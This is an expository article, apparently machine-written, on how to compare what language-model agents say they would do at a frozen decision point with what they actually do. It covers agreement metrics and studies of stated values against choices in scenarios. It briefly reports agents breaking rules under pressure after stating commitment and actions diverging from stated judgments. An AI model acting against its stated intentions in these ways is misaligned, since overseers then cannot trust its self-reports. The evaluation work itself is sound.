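# Stated choices versus continued behavior of language-model agents at the same decision point

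## Quizzing an agent and letting it continue

A language-model agent is a software system in which a large language model works through a task by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. The action may be a web search, a terminal command, a file edit or a final answer. An agent may take hundreds of steps without human input, so its performance depends on many small decisions that nobody reviews. Researchers who want to rate those decisions can stop the agent and ask what it would do, or let it continue and watch what it does. Asking usually takes fewer resources, and several recent scores of agents' judgment are based on it. Experiments are needed to tell whether asking gives the same result as watching, and the answer depends a good deal on exactly what the researchers ask.

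### The loop and its decision points

Many agents follow a pattern called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. At each step the model writes a line of reasoning and names an action. Software then carries out the action and appends the result, called the observation, to the text the model reads at the next step. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) describes this formally. Given a task x and a history τ of past actions and observations, the agent draws its next action from a probability distribution π(· | x, τ), so it may act differently on two occasions with the same task and history.

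In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) give an agent eight actions to answer a question that requires two linked facts. The agent can search a small set of encyclopedia paragraphs, look up a keyword in the article it has open, or finish by giving an answer. The researchers can break the search tool without telling the agent, so that every query returns a paragraph about something else. If the first five searches fail this way, the agent has three actions left. It can rephrase its query and search again in case the tool has recovered, or it can answer from what the model retains from training. The tool recovers after one, two or three failures in some conditions and never recovers in others, so neither always persisting nor always giving up is the right policy.

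A *decision point* is a step like this one, where the agent could sensibly do more than one thing next. A *frozen state* is everything in the agent's context at a decision point, saved so that an evaluator can replay it. In the example, it contains the instructions, the question, the agent's five queries with the reasoning behind them, and five irrelevant paragraphs. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) uses the term "decision state" for nearly the same thing, the current observation and the interaction history.

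Saving the state faithfully takes some care because of the *harness*, the software that passes observations to the model, runs its actions and can restrict them. A harness may also manage the context and organise the agent's planning, as in the systems that *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compares. The harness in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) shortened older tool results as a run went on, while new results entered in full, so the log of such a run contains text that the model could no longer see. An evaluator who rebuilds the state from the log, instead of from the prompt the harness assembled at that step, will question an agent that has more information than the real one had.

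A harness can also remove the choice. In one condition, Zhang and colleagues' harness withdrew the search and lookup actions once the agent had judged five results in a row useless. The agent then answered because of the harness's rule, so the fact that it answered doesn't show what it would have chosen if it could still search.

### The question on a scratch copy

From a frozen state, the evaluator can let the run go on without adding anything. What the agent does next is the *continuation*, which contains its revealed choice, such as another search. Alternatively, the evaluator can ask the model a question at the frozen state, such as "Would you search again or answer now?" This question is a *probe*, and the model's reply is the stated choice.

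To question an agent and also see what it does next from the same point, the evaluator duplicates the conversation, asks the question in the duplicate, and discards the duplicate after reading the reply. The original run never contains the question or the reply. Zhang and colleagues used such a *scratch copy* to ask whether the latest search result had been useful, with the instruction "Reply with exactly one word: USEFUL or USELESS." They read at most eight tokens (word fragments) of the reply. On further copies, they asked the agent for its probability of ending up correct if it kept searching and if it answered at once. For most runs, they asked these questions afterwards by replaying the recorded histories. The method can reveal a mismatch between an agent's answers and its behavior. In one run they print, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 called every result irrelevant but kept searching until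 it ran out of actions.

Leaving the question in the run would be simpler, but it could change what the agent does next, because a model's output depends on everything in its context, including its own earlier replies. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured this effect in 22 open-weight models by placing a Yes or a No in the model's own previous turn and recording how far that word shifted its answer to a different question about the same thing. For example, a Yes to whether chess is a sport changes the probability a model gives to chess being mainly a hobby. For some pairs of questions, a first Yes made a second Yes more likely, and for others less likely. In one model, changing the system prompt was enough to reverse how the attention heads read the earlier answer. An evaluator therefore could not estimate the bias once and subtract it.

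Armstrong's models answered one-word survey questions, but one condition in Zhang and colleagues' experiment is closer to running a search agent. They wrote the agent's judgment of each result into the history, along with a running count of useless results, and asked the agent to weigh continuing against answering. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, began to answer early regardless of the evidence, and its average success rose from 0.19 to 0.36. Average success changed by 0.02 or less for two other models of about the same size. The researchers also told the agents to follow the decisions they had written down, so the change in Qwen2.5-7B can't be attributed to the question alone. Still, an evaluator who left such text in the run might observe an agent that behaved differently from the one under study. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, recommend a fresh session for every prompt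 for the same reason, though they assert the bias from earlier text without measuring it. Such text can also affect more than the next step. In an illustrative replay in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a change early in the context altered later turns of the conversation, although the final score changed only slightly.

Asking a question in a scratch copy keeps it from affecting the run, but the question can still affect the answer. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, trained readouts of four states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) from the internal activations of eight models. They compared the reading just after a request to rate one of these states with the reading just after the user's ordinary next message. The request shifted the reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did a neutral question about the length of the previous reply.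 These shifts occurred even though Martorell and Bianchi kept their questions out of the ongoing conversation, much as a scratch copy does. Their models were small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and they measured states such as wellbeing, not choices between searching and answering. Still, the finding gives a reason to doubt that a model answering a probe is in the same internal condition as the model that would otherwise have acted.

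### Four questions under one name

Researchers use "stated choice", or a similar term, for answers to at least four different questions. After five searches have failed, an evaluator might ask the agent which option is best, which it would take, or how likely it is to take each. The evaluator might also ask, outside any run, whether an agent should generally abandon a source that keeps failing.

Asking which option is *best* calls for an assessment of the options, which can come from a model other than the one that produced the run. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, froze software and machine-learning runs at points where two directions were open, hid all the later work, and had 14 models pick the better direction. Most of those models had no part in the runs. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) uses 3,000 frozen decisions in a similar way. The judging model sees the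 task, the tools, the history and a proposed action, and rates the proposal. Neither design requires the judge to act on its judgment. The answer also depends on the standard for "best". Zhang and colleagues' basic prompt mentioned neither the limit of eight actions nor that an unanswered question counted as wrong. An agent that assumed searches carried no penalty could, without contradicting itself, rate one more search as the best move and be marked wrong for it.

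When an agent is asked which option it *would take*, it has to predict its own behavior. For *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic took 129 moments from its researchers' working sessions with its model Claude, each just before the researcher went off on a detour. It showed various Claude models only the earlier work and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's step was better than the human's. So the question asked for a prediction, but the scoring treated the reply as a judgment about what to do. The prediction and the judgment can differ because an agent may recognise a good move and still not make it. One plausible reason for this is that the probe and the run end in different kinds of text. The probe ends in a question, which the model has been trained to answer with something that sounds sensible, while the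 run ends in a tool result, which the model usually follows with another tool call.

When an agent names a single option, its answer doesn't show how likely it was to choose that option. One agent may be 55% likely to search again and another 99% likely, and both will truthfully reply "search". Asking how likely the agent is to take each option would distinguish them if models could report their own probabilities, but it is uncertain whether they can. Martorell and Bianchi found that the numbers their models gave were only weakly related to internal readings taken before the question. Zhang and colleagues collected a different kind of estimate, the chance of *success* after each option. An agent may estimate a higher chance of success from answering now and still be nearly certain to search.

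Questions about what a model values in general do not use a frozen state. Gu and colleagues, for example, asked models whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations, then had them pick a pronoun for a nurse or an engineer. A general answer leaves out what makes a particular case hard, so nearly any agent can give a good one. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents built on three models stated their commitment to following the rules before they met a scenario. Every run scored at least 4 out of 5 for commitment, but between 2.9% and 6.2% of runs, depending on the model, then broke the rules under pressure. Because the stated commitments were so similar, they could not be used to predict which runs would break the rules.

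### Stated and revealed preference in economics

In economics, a stated preference is what people report that they prefer, and a revealed preference is what an observer infers from choices that require them to give something up. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) cites Paul Samuelson's 1948 work and a 2001 study by John List and Craig Gallet for the finding that the two differ systematically in people. Gu and colleagues, drawing on the same literature, attribute the difference to stated preferences tending to reflect ideals, intentions and socially desirable responses, while real choices involve trade-offs. People are also poor at putting their preferences into words. In the experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), human subjects conveyed what they wanted to an AI system more accurately by making choices than by writing instructions. By analogy,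 a *stated–revealed gap* in a language model is a mismatch between what it endorses when asked and what it chooses in context.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a revealed preference in a language model. Gu and colleagues treat a model's choice in a concrete written scenario, such as a car about to hit five pedestrians, as its revealed preference. Wang and colleagues object that this choice is still hypothetical because nothing follows from it. In their own experiments, a model chose between two tasks and then had to do the one it had chosen. By that standard, what matters is whether the choice has consequences for the model. Letting an agent continue meets the standard without any special setup, because an agent that searches again has one fewer action left.

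### Why evaluators force the choice

Most of the scores discussed here come from a *forced choice*, a question the model must answer by picking one of the supplied options. Forced choices are attractive partly because they cost little. Wang and colleagues spent about $800 on model calls to test 20 models on well over a thousand pairs of options each, even though the models also had to start work on what they chose. Observing agents do real research costs far more. In an open-ended project that Anthropic describes, Claude agents worked for 800 cumulative hours and used roughly $18,000 of computing.

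This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the forced choice. To see whether the agent with the broken search tool searches again, an evaluator only has to let it take one more step, which requires one model call. Continuations require many calls when the choice is a direction that becomes clear only over many steps, such as which hypothesis to pursue, or when the evaluator wants to know how the choice turned out. Research agents face many such choices.

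Quiz answers are also simple to score. Pan and colleagues labeled each of their 502 questions according to how the recorded work had turned out, so they could mark a reply by comparing its choice with the label. A grader of a continuation has to read what the agent did and decide which option, if any, it corresponds to. An agent with the broken tool, for example, might look up a keyword in the last article it opened, which is neither a new search nor an answer.

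Forced choices also let evaluators compare agents on the same decisions. All 14 of Pan and colleagues' models faced the same frozen states through the same interface. Two agents left to run no longer face the same decisions after the first step where they act differently. Pan and colleagues did not rely on the outcome of a single run because it depends not only on the quality of the decision but also on how well the agent carries it out and on luck in the environment.

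Many models change their answer when the options are swapped, which is a known defect of this format. Pan and colleagues asked every question in both orders and counted it as correct only if the model was right both times, which lowers the score for random guessing from 50% to 25%. Wang and colleagues found large position biases in several models, then estimated the effect and removed it statistically. Both corrections make the measurement of the stated choice more accurate, but neither provides evidence about how the agent acts when the run continues.

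People who use these scores mostly want to know whether an agent working alone will drop a dead source or a failing line of research. When the run continues from a frozen state, how often does the agent take the option it named there? Where it takes a different one, what can we still learn about the agent from a score based on its answers?

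## Measuring how often the answer and the run agree

The simplest measure is the *agreement rate*, the share of decision points at which one probe answer names the action the agent takes in one continuation from the same frozen state. Suppose an evaluator saves 100 decision points from the agent with the broken search tool and finds a match at 60 of them. The other 40 may not all be cases of the agent acting against its word, because the agent may also act differently in two continuations from the same frozen state. The evaluator can't interpret the 60% without knowing how often that happens.

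### Two distributions at one state

At a frozen state, let p(a) be the probability that a continuation takes action a, and q(a) the probability that the probe answer names it. An evaluator estimates both by sampling repeatedly. For example, *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) drew ten responses from each model at each of 400 states taken from agents' runs. Because the scratch copy does not affect the run, a probe answer and a continuation are independent draws, and the probability that they match is the sum of q(a) × p(a) over all actions.

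*Self-agreement* is the chance that two continuations from the same frozen state take the same action. It equals the sum of the squared action probabilities, Σ p(a)². Suppose an agent searches again with probability 0.6, looks up a keyword with probability 0.3 and answers from memory with probability 0.1. Its self-agreement is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46.

A third measure, *total variation distance*, is half the sum of the absolute differences between p(a) and q(a) over all actions a. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no action in common. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes it as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. The table gives the agreement rate and distance for four possible probes of the invented agent.

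| Probe answers | Agreement rate | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 60% | 0.4 |
| A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 46% | 0 |
| A or B, half the time each | 45% | 0.2 |
| Always B | 30% | 0.7 |

The probe that always names A has the highest agreement rate possible here, because A is the agent's most common action. But its answers leave out the 40% of continuations in which the agent does something else. The probe that names each action exactly as often as the agent takes it scores 14 points lower, about the same as one that never mentions answering from memory.

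Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, found a similar conflict when they used language models to predict how real people had answered surveys. They gave three models progressively more information about each person. In 26% of the steps, the model predicted individuals more accurately but its overall distribution of answers moved further from the population's, or the reverse. On a question about immigration, for example, one model predicted more individuals correctly while its share of "quite good" answers rose from 35% to 44%, further from the 31% of people who had chosen that answer.

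An agreement rate therefore means little without self-agreement beside it. Suppose a second agent takes A 98% of the time, and B and C 1% each. Its self-agreement is 96%, and a probe that agrees with it only 60% of the time must give an answer other than A about four times in ten. For the first agent, 60% was the best possible result. The highest achievable agreement rate lies between the self-agreement and its square root, so a self-agreement of 46% puts it between 46% and 68%. Dividing the agreement rate by self-agreement would be misleading, because a probe that always answers A would score 130% for the first agent. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) makes a related adjustment by comparing models' predictions of their own behavior with the best score that measurement noise allows.

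Small samples distort all of these numbers. Estimating self-agreement by squaring the observed frequencies counts each continuation as agreeing with itself, which raises the invented agent's 46% to about 51% on average with ten continuations. Comparing each continuation only with the other nine removes the error. Distance has a similar problem, since ten draws from the agent's own distribution differ from it by about 0.15 on average. Arabi and colleagues subtract the distance a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws, and an evaluator could do the same when comparing probes with continuations.

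### Correcting for chance

If an agent nearly always does the same thing, a probe's answers can often match its actions even when they don't depend on the particular state. Cohen's kappa is the usual correction. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026) uses it to compare two evaluators' labels and defines it as (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement), where expected agreement is calculated from how often each evaluator uses each label. Suppose that, across many states, an agent searches again in 90% of continuations and names searching in 90% of probe answers. Unrelated answers and actions would then match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an observed agreement of 84% would give a kappa of only 0.11.

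Kappa does not replace self-agreement, because it corrects for chance agreement and not for variation between the agent's own runs. If an evaluator drew many probe answers and continuations at a single state, kappa would be near zero even for the probe that matches the invented agent exactly, because the draws are independent and observed and expected agreement are therefore both 46%. Kappa is informative across states, where it indicates whether the probe answers change when the agent's behavior changes. Also computing kappa between pairs of continuations would show how high it could reasonably go for that agent.

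### Actions the menu leaves out

A forced choice between searching and answering leaves out the keyword lookup. If a quarter of continuations take an action missing from the menu, agreement cannot exceed 75%, however accurate the answers are on the rest. The distance cannot fall below 0.25, because the probe gives no probability to those actions.

Dropping continuations in which the agent takes an unlisted action raises the agreement rate. If 60 of 100 continuations match the probe and 25 contain an unlisted action, the agreement rate is 60% over all 100 and 80% over the remaining 75. The higher figure measures only how often the probe is right when the agent picks a listed option. Arabi and colleagues face a similar problem with replies that contain no valid outcome, and they keep these in the calculation by assigning them an extra symbol. An evaluator can likewise count "something else"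 as an action and report its share.

Adding a "something else" option to the probe can affect how the agent chooses among the existing options. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SameFact*, built 300 pairs of agent states that differ in one fact, such as whether a policy permits an upload. They measured how far the chance of taking a proposed action fell when the fact made it unsafe. One menu allowed only the proposed action or stopping, and the other also allowed alternative actions. Under a prompt that let the agent carry on naturally, the wider menu reduced this drop from 42.1 to 9.7 percentage points in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and raised it from 19.9 to 38.2 in Mistral Small. Yet the six models chose an alternative in only 111 of 43,200 responses. So an evaluator who sees agents rarely choose the alternatives can't conclude that the menu had no influence.

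Presenting the choice as a checkpoint decision, with cues that nothing would follow it, increased the effect by 8.4 to 29.3 points in all six models. Typical probes contain similar cues. The low rate of alternatives is probably partly due to the design, because every state came with a proposed action. An agent deciding what to investigate next has no proposed action to start from and would presumably choose something outside a menu more often.

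### Which free action counts as which option

How an evaluator maps free actions to options can change the score as much as the agent's behavior does. For example, if ten continuations all search again, with a differently worded query each time, self-agreement is 100% when the evaluator compares tool names and zero when it compares exact text.

Studies differ in what they count as the same action. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the sequence of tool names from the arguments passed to each tool, and predicts that agents will be much more consistent in the tool sequence. *Don't Overthink It* (2026) compares repeated next actions after converting them to lower case and removing punctuation and extra spaces. That is enough for simple commands but would still treat two paraphrased queries as different. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) uses a language-inference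 model to judge whether actions differ in meaning, which handles paraphrases but adds that model's errors.

How finely to map actions to answers depends on the probe. If it asks whether the agent would search again, any search should count. If it asks which of three hypotheses the agent would pursue, the evaluator has to read the search query to see which one the agent is pursuing. Agreement and self-agreement need the same mapping, since a coarse mapping raises both. A finer mapping also makes the chance correction less useful. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) notes that chance agreement approaches zero when models answer freely instead of choosing from a list. Whoever does the mapping should not see the probe answer, because they could easily read an ambiguous action as whatever the agent said it would do.

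### The next action and the eventual one

An agent may say it would answer now, then look up one keyword before answering. Its stated choice then disagrees with its next action but agrees with what it finally did. An agent can also say it would keep searching, then search once more and give up. Here the stated choice agrees with the next action but not with how the run ended.

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) measures how often the first actions of repeated runs match. Separately, it compares whole runs by the types of action they contain, how often each type occurs and in what order. An advantage of comparing first actions is that every run starts from the same context. Chen and colleagues also recorded only the first response, before any tool ran, so their results concern the agent's next action and not how the run would have ended.

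Scoring actions beyond the next one brings in information that the model did not have when it answered the probe. If the search tool recovers on the next query, an agent that said it would search once and then stop may sensibly go on. Counting this as a stated–revealed gap would penalize the agent for using new information. One way to limit this problem is to compare later actions only where the runs have reached equivalent states. *GraphACM* (2026) does this for repeated runs by merging equivalent states into shared nodes of a graph and recording the actions taken from each node. When the choice is between research directions, though, the next action may not show which one the agent chose, since opening a data file is compatible with any hypothesis. The evaluator then has to allow more steps, and should fix the number before looking at the results.

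### Matching averages, mismatched states

An evaluator may also compare the overall frequencies of an agent's probe answers and its continuations, without comparing them state by state. These frequencies can match perfectly even when every probe answer is wrong. Suppose an agent is tested at 100 frozen states, 50 where the last search result was partly relevant and 50 where it was useless. When asked, the agent says it would search again at the first 50 and answer at the other 50. When it runs, it does the opposite. Searching accounts for half of its probe answers and half of its actions, but the agreement rate is zero.

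Matching averages don't determine how often an agent's stated choices match its actions. If an agent with two options says it would search at 70% of states and does search at 70%, its agreement rate could be anything from 40% to 100%. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) proves the corresponding bounds for two models' correct answers, to show that a compressed model can have the same accuracy as the original while getting different questions right.

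The same problem appears when language models stand in for human subjects. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) tested them on conjoint experiments, in which people choose between profiles that differ in several attributes. The models reproduced fairly accurately how often people chose each attribute, but did not consistently reproduce individual choices. Such a model can match the average preference for high-skill profiles but miss how people trade skill off against country of origin.

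Rankings discard even more information. One agent might say it would search at 80% of states but search at 60%, while another says 50% but searches at 30%. The probes rank the two agents correctly but overstate how often each one searches. A rank correlation between the values a model states and those it acts on has the same limitation. An aggregate match may still be enough to estimate how often an agent will abandon a line of research, but it doesn't show whether to trust the agent's answer at a particular step.

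### Stating a distribution and acting on it

Drawing many probe answers at every state takes a lot of work, so an evaluator might instead ask the model once for the probability of each action and compute the distance between that distribution and the actions in the continuations. This assumes that a model that can state a distribution also acts according to it. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found that models often do not. They asked three Gemini models to act as a security agent that picks one of four servers to inspect, and told them to select each with equal probability. Over 1,024 separate calls, an attacker who hit the least-inspected server would have succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if the choices had been equal.

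In other tests, the models described the requested distribution well in their written reasoning, but the numbers they produced still clustered on a few values such as 7 and 42. Neither changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is, nor turning off the reasoning solved the problem. When the prompt included a random number, however, all but the smallest models tested could convert it into a correct draw from a simple list. Models asked to pick evenly from a list of game moves favored different moves when the list was reordered.

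Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, compared how well models describe a distribution with how well they sample from it, mainly using the older model GPT-4o. When asked to draw A 70% of the time and B 30%, GPT-4o returned A in all 200 calls, yet it described the distribution correctly in a single call. Over five such targets, its average distance from the target was 0.03 when it described the distribution and between 0.43 and 0.52, depending on the prompt, when it gave one answer per call. In three model families, the versions trained to follow instructions sampled worse than the versions without that training. Training aimed at sampling can improve it. Arabi and colleagues trained a small model to simulate a coin that should land heads with probability 0.005, which reduced the model's probability of heads from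 0.678 to 0.041.

In all these experiments the prompt specified the distribution. An agent deciding whether to search again has no such target, and the experiments did not test whether it could report its own tendencies. They do remove one reason to trust a probe that asks for probabilities, because a sensible-looking distribution is no evidence that the agent acts at those rates. The invented agent might report 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and then search again in every continuation. Its stated probabilities would be a distance of 0.4 from its behavior, while an answer naming only its most likely action would match every continuation. An evaluator who wants to use stated probabilities therefore has to check them against repeated continuations, at least on a sample of states.

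Repeated one-option probes have a related weakness. When Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer survey questions 50 times in the role of the same person, it gave the same answer every time in 57% of cases. If a model picks A on every probe, that may reflect how it answers quizzes, and is not evidence that the agent will always do A when it continues.

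## Stated values against choices in written scenarios

Most of the evidence for a stated–revealed gap in language models comes from experiments that don't run an agent. Researchers ask a model which general principle it puts first, then compare the answer with its choices in concrete written situations. The size of the gap they find depends heavily on how they ask the two questions.

### A principle and its test cases

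Gu and colleagues wrote 23 general questions on subjects such as risk, fairness and moral dilemmas, and attached several scenarios to each. They asked each general question in ten paraphrases and measured the share of answers that endorsed a given principle. They then measured the share of scenarios in which the model picked the option that fits that principle.

Their two measures are the plain difference between the two shares and the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If s(a) is the share of general answers that favor principle a, and r(a) is the share of scenario choices that fit it, the divergence is the sum of r(a) × log(r(a)/s(a)) over the competing principles. It is zero when the shares match, and it grows quickly when the model often makes a choice in the scenarios that its general answers rarely favored. The same 40-point gap between shares can give different divergences. Using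 natural logarithms, a model that endorses a principle 90% of the time and follows it in half the scenarios has a divergence of 0.51, while a model that endorses it half the time and follows it in 90% of scenarios has a divergence of 0.37.

The two shares differed by an average of 37 points for GPT-4.1 and 36 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the average divergence was 0.70 for GPT-4.1 and 0.42 for Gemini. These results don't support Gu and colleagues' conclusion that context has a deeper effect on GPT-4.1's internal reasoning, because both measures use the same two shares and neither measures anything inside the model. GPT-4.1's divergence could be higher just because it answered the general questions more uniformly. On one question about risk, its two shares were 100 points apart. The divergence formula gives infinity in that case, so the reported 2.51 must depend on some adjustment for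 zero shares.

The individual questions are more informative than the averages. Asked in general terms, GPT-4.1 accepted sacrificing one life to save five, and in a scenario it steered a car into one person to spare five pedestrians. It stayed on course when swerving would hit two people. Gu and colleagues count this as a departure from the model's stated principle, but the general question mentioned only one life for five, and a model can accept that trade and refuse a worse one without contradiction. Another general question asked whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, but its scenarios had the model play Peter or Kate and choose a partner. This compares a belief about people with a choice made in role-play.

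Comparing one scenario with another avoids this problem. GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive candidate when it answered as Peter, but the richer one when it answered as Kate and was offered men with the same looks and incomes as Peter's candidates. When the researchers asked for its reasons, it cited compatibility and did not mention gender, the only thing that had changed. So a small change in the situation can alter a model's choice, whatever principle the model endorsed beforehand.

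Gu and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but left it out of the comparison. It made choices in the scenarios but gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, even though the prompts required a choice.

### Letting the model decline

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how much the gap between stated values and choices depends on whether a model may decline to choose. They ran 24 models through LitmusValues, a procedure from *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It covers 16 values, such as privacy, truthfulness and creativity, which Chiu and colleagues drew from the published principles of Anthropic and OpenAI. To measure stated values, researchers ask the model which value matters more in every possible pair.

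The revealed half uses AIRiskDilemmas, a set of scenarios with two possible actions each. Chiu and colleagues started from 1,040 short questions, such as whether the model would lie to save a sick child. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet expand each one into ten detailed dilemmas and used 3,000 of these for testing. In a typical dilemma, the model is an AI system monitoring a clinical trial and must decide whether to report a lie. A language model labeled the values behind each action, and human annotators checked the labels. For example, reporting the lie might count for truthfulness, and letting it stand to save a life might count for protection and care. Each choice is a win for every value behind the chosen action and a loss for every value behind the other. Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess, turn these wins and losses into a ranking of the values.

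*Spearman's rank correlation* then compares the stated ranking with the revealed one. It is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. With 16 values, a value's two ranks typically differ by about 3.6 places at a correlation of 0.7, 5.8 places at 0.2 and 6.5 places at 0.

When models had to choose both when stating their values and in the dilemmas, the correlation between the two varied widely between models. In a second version, models could also answer "equal" or "depends" when stating their values, and Mahajan and colleagues dropped those answers before ranking the values. Correlations rose markedly, for example from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. In a third version, models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, and the correlation fell to near zero or below for many of them.

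The models often declined to choose, and between 48.2% and 100% of their stated answers were neutral, depending on the model. In the dilemmas, the Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models still mostly chose an action, while versions of Mistral's 8B model declined in nearly every case. The improvement in the second version suggests that a forced choice mixes firm preferences with answers a model gives only because it has to. But letting models decline also leaves less data. The stated half has 240 ordered pairs in five wordings, or 1,200 questions, so if a model declines 95% of them, the ranking of its 16 values rests on about 60 answers.

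The drop in the third version probably has the same cause. When most dilemmas produce no decision, the remaining choices are too few and too selective to rank 16 values reliably. Two unrelated rankings of 16 items also correlate beyond ±0.5 about one time in twenty, so a slightly negative result for a single model is indistinguishable from zero. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence that models act against their stated values.

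The choice of version also affects comparisons between models. Mahajan and colleagues had scores for 16 of the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. When only the stated half allowed neutral answers, more capable models tended to have higher stated–revealed correlations (a rank correlation of 0.58 between capability and consistency). The other two versions showed no significant relationship (rank correlations of −0.20 and −0.04).

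An agent in the middle of a run can't answer "depends". Unless it stops to ask its user, whatever it does next amounts to a choice. The forced dilemmas are closer to acting in that respect, but like any single answer, they don't show how weak a preference is. Asking again would not have shown it either, because Mahajan and colleagues used settings under which a model gives essentially the same answer to the same prompt every time.

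Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's own stated ranking into its system prompt and telling it to follow the higher-ranked value in any conflict. When they ran the dilemmas again, a few models, including Gemma-3-4B, improved modestly, but many got worse, and the correlation fell for the Claude models as a group. An earlier study by Liu and colleagues had improved alignment by about 23% with three values and about 4% with six, so the length of the ranking may be part of the problem.

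The scoring may also be part of the reason the correlation falls below 1. Suppose a model ranks protection first and care last, and follows that order strictly. Whenever both values support the same action, care also gets a win, so its rating rises even though the model gave it no weight. A model that followed the prompt perfectly would therefore still not reach a correlation of 1.

### Values, actions and advice

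Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, made stated values and choices easier to compare by testing both in the same country and topic. Their framework, ValueActionLens, covers every combination of 12 countries, 11 topics such as health and religion, and 56 values from a standard list in psychology. For each combination, a model wrote two first-person actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it, for a total of 14,784 actions. The tested models rated their agreement with the value in that setting and, in a separate prompt, picked one of the two actions. Shen and colleagues used eight wordings of each task and averaged the answers.

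Shen and colleagues mainly use the F1 score, which here measures how well the "disagree" answers in one half match those in the other. Average scores ran from about 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, and they describe the misalignment as substantial. But the two answers differed in only 14.3% to 19.2% of the 7,392 cases, depending on the model. F1 can be low even when the answers rarely differ because it ignores the many cases in which the model agrees with the value and picks the action that expresses it. Roughly 70% to 80% of all answers were "agree". If two unrelated answers were each "agree" 75% of the time, they would match in 62.5% of cases, so a match of 85% gives a kappa of about 0.6. The stated values in this study thus carry a good deal of information about the chosen actions.

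The direction of the mismatches also differs between models. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, GPT-3.5-turbo disagreed with a value and then picked the action that expresses it. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly did the reverse, agreeing with a value and then picking the action that rejects it. Some of these cases are not real contradictions. In one, a model endorsed loyalty in American religious life but chose to publicly criticize fellow believers when it disagreed with them rather than support them in every instance. Most people who value loyalty would also reject unconditional support.

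*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) let models write freely instead of choosing between two options, as the models above did. Its VALDI framework contains 4,941 scenarios in which a user asks for advice. For each scenario, the model first rated whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten values. It then wrote the advice, and two other models identified which values the text promoted or discouraged. Because the ratings and the advice concern the same scenario, this design is closer to a probe at a frozen state than the others are.

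GPT-4o's advice matched its ratings with an average F1 score of 0.45 over the three labels, compared with about 0.30 for random labels. The corresponding distance looks much less alarming, at about 3.4 steps in total over the ten values, where moving from "encourage" to "neutral" is one step. The scoring also treats a value that the advice never mentions as neutral, so a model that rates tradition as "encourage" but leaves it out of a short reply loses points without having acted against its stated value. The automatic labels add further error, since their kappa with human annotators was about 0.62.

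Rakshit and colleagues also had the models reason in four steps before writing. On a sample of 500 scenarios, this lowered the scores of three of the four models (Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.477 to 0.432) and slightly raised Gemini 3 Flash's. GPT-4o often considered values such as achievement and power in its reasoning and then left them out of its advice. Rewriting the finished advice to fit the ratings raised GPT-4o's score from 0.45 to 0.58, while correcting only the reasoning raised it from 0.43 to 0.44. The same automatic labeling was used to guide the rewriting and to score the result, which inflates the gain somewhat. However, human raters also preferred the rewritten advice in about two-thirds of comparisons that weren't ties.

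### Trust ratings and bets

Algorithm aversion is the tendency of people to distrust predictions made by algorithms, even accurate ones. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) adapted two human-subject experiments on this tendency for eight language models available in mid-2024. In the first, the models rated their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm from 1 to 100 for 27 tasks, such as piloting a plane or recommending music. All eight trusted the human more on average, by 5 to 31 points depending on the model.

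In the second experiment, the models saw ten past predictions each from a human and an algorithm, along with the correct outcomes, and bet $100 on one of the two sources. One source was 90% accurate and the other 50%, and the algorithm was the better one in half the trials. A model that always bet on the better source would therefore choose the algorithm in 50% of trials. When the predictions were about students' performance, the models chose it in 69.9%. The median model was 2.6 times as likely to favor the human in its ratings as in its bets.

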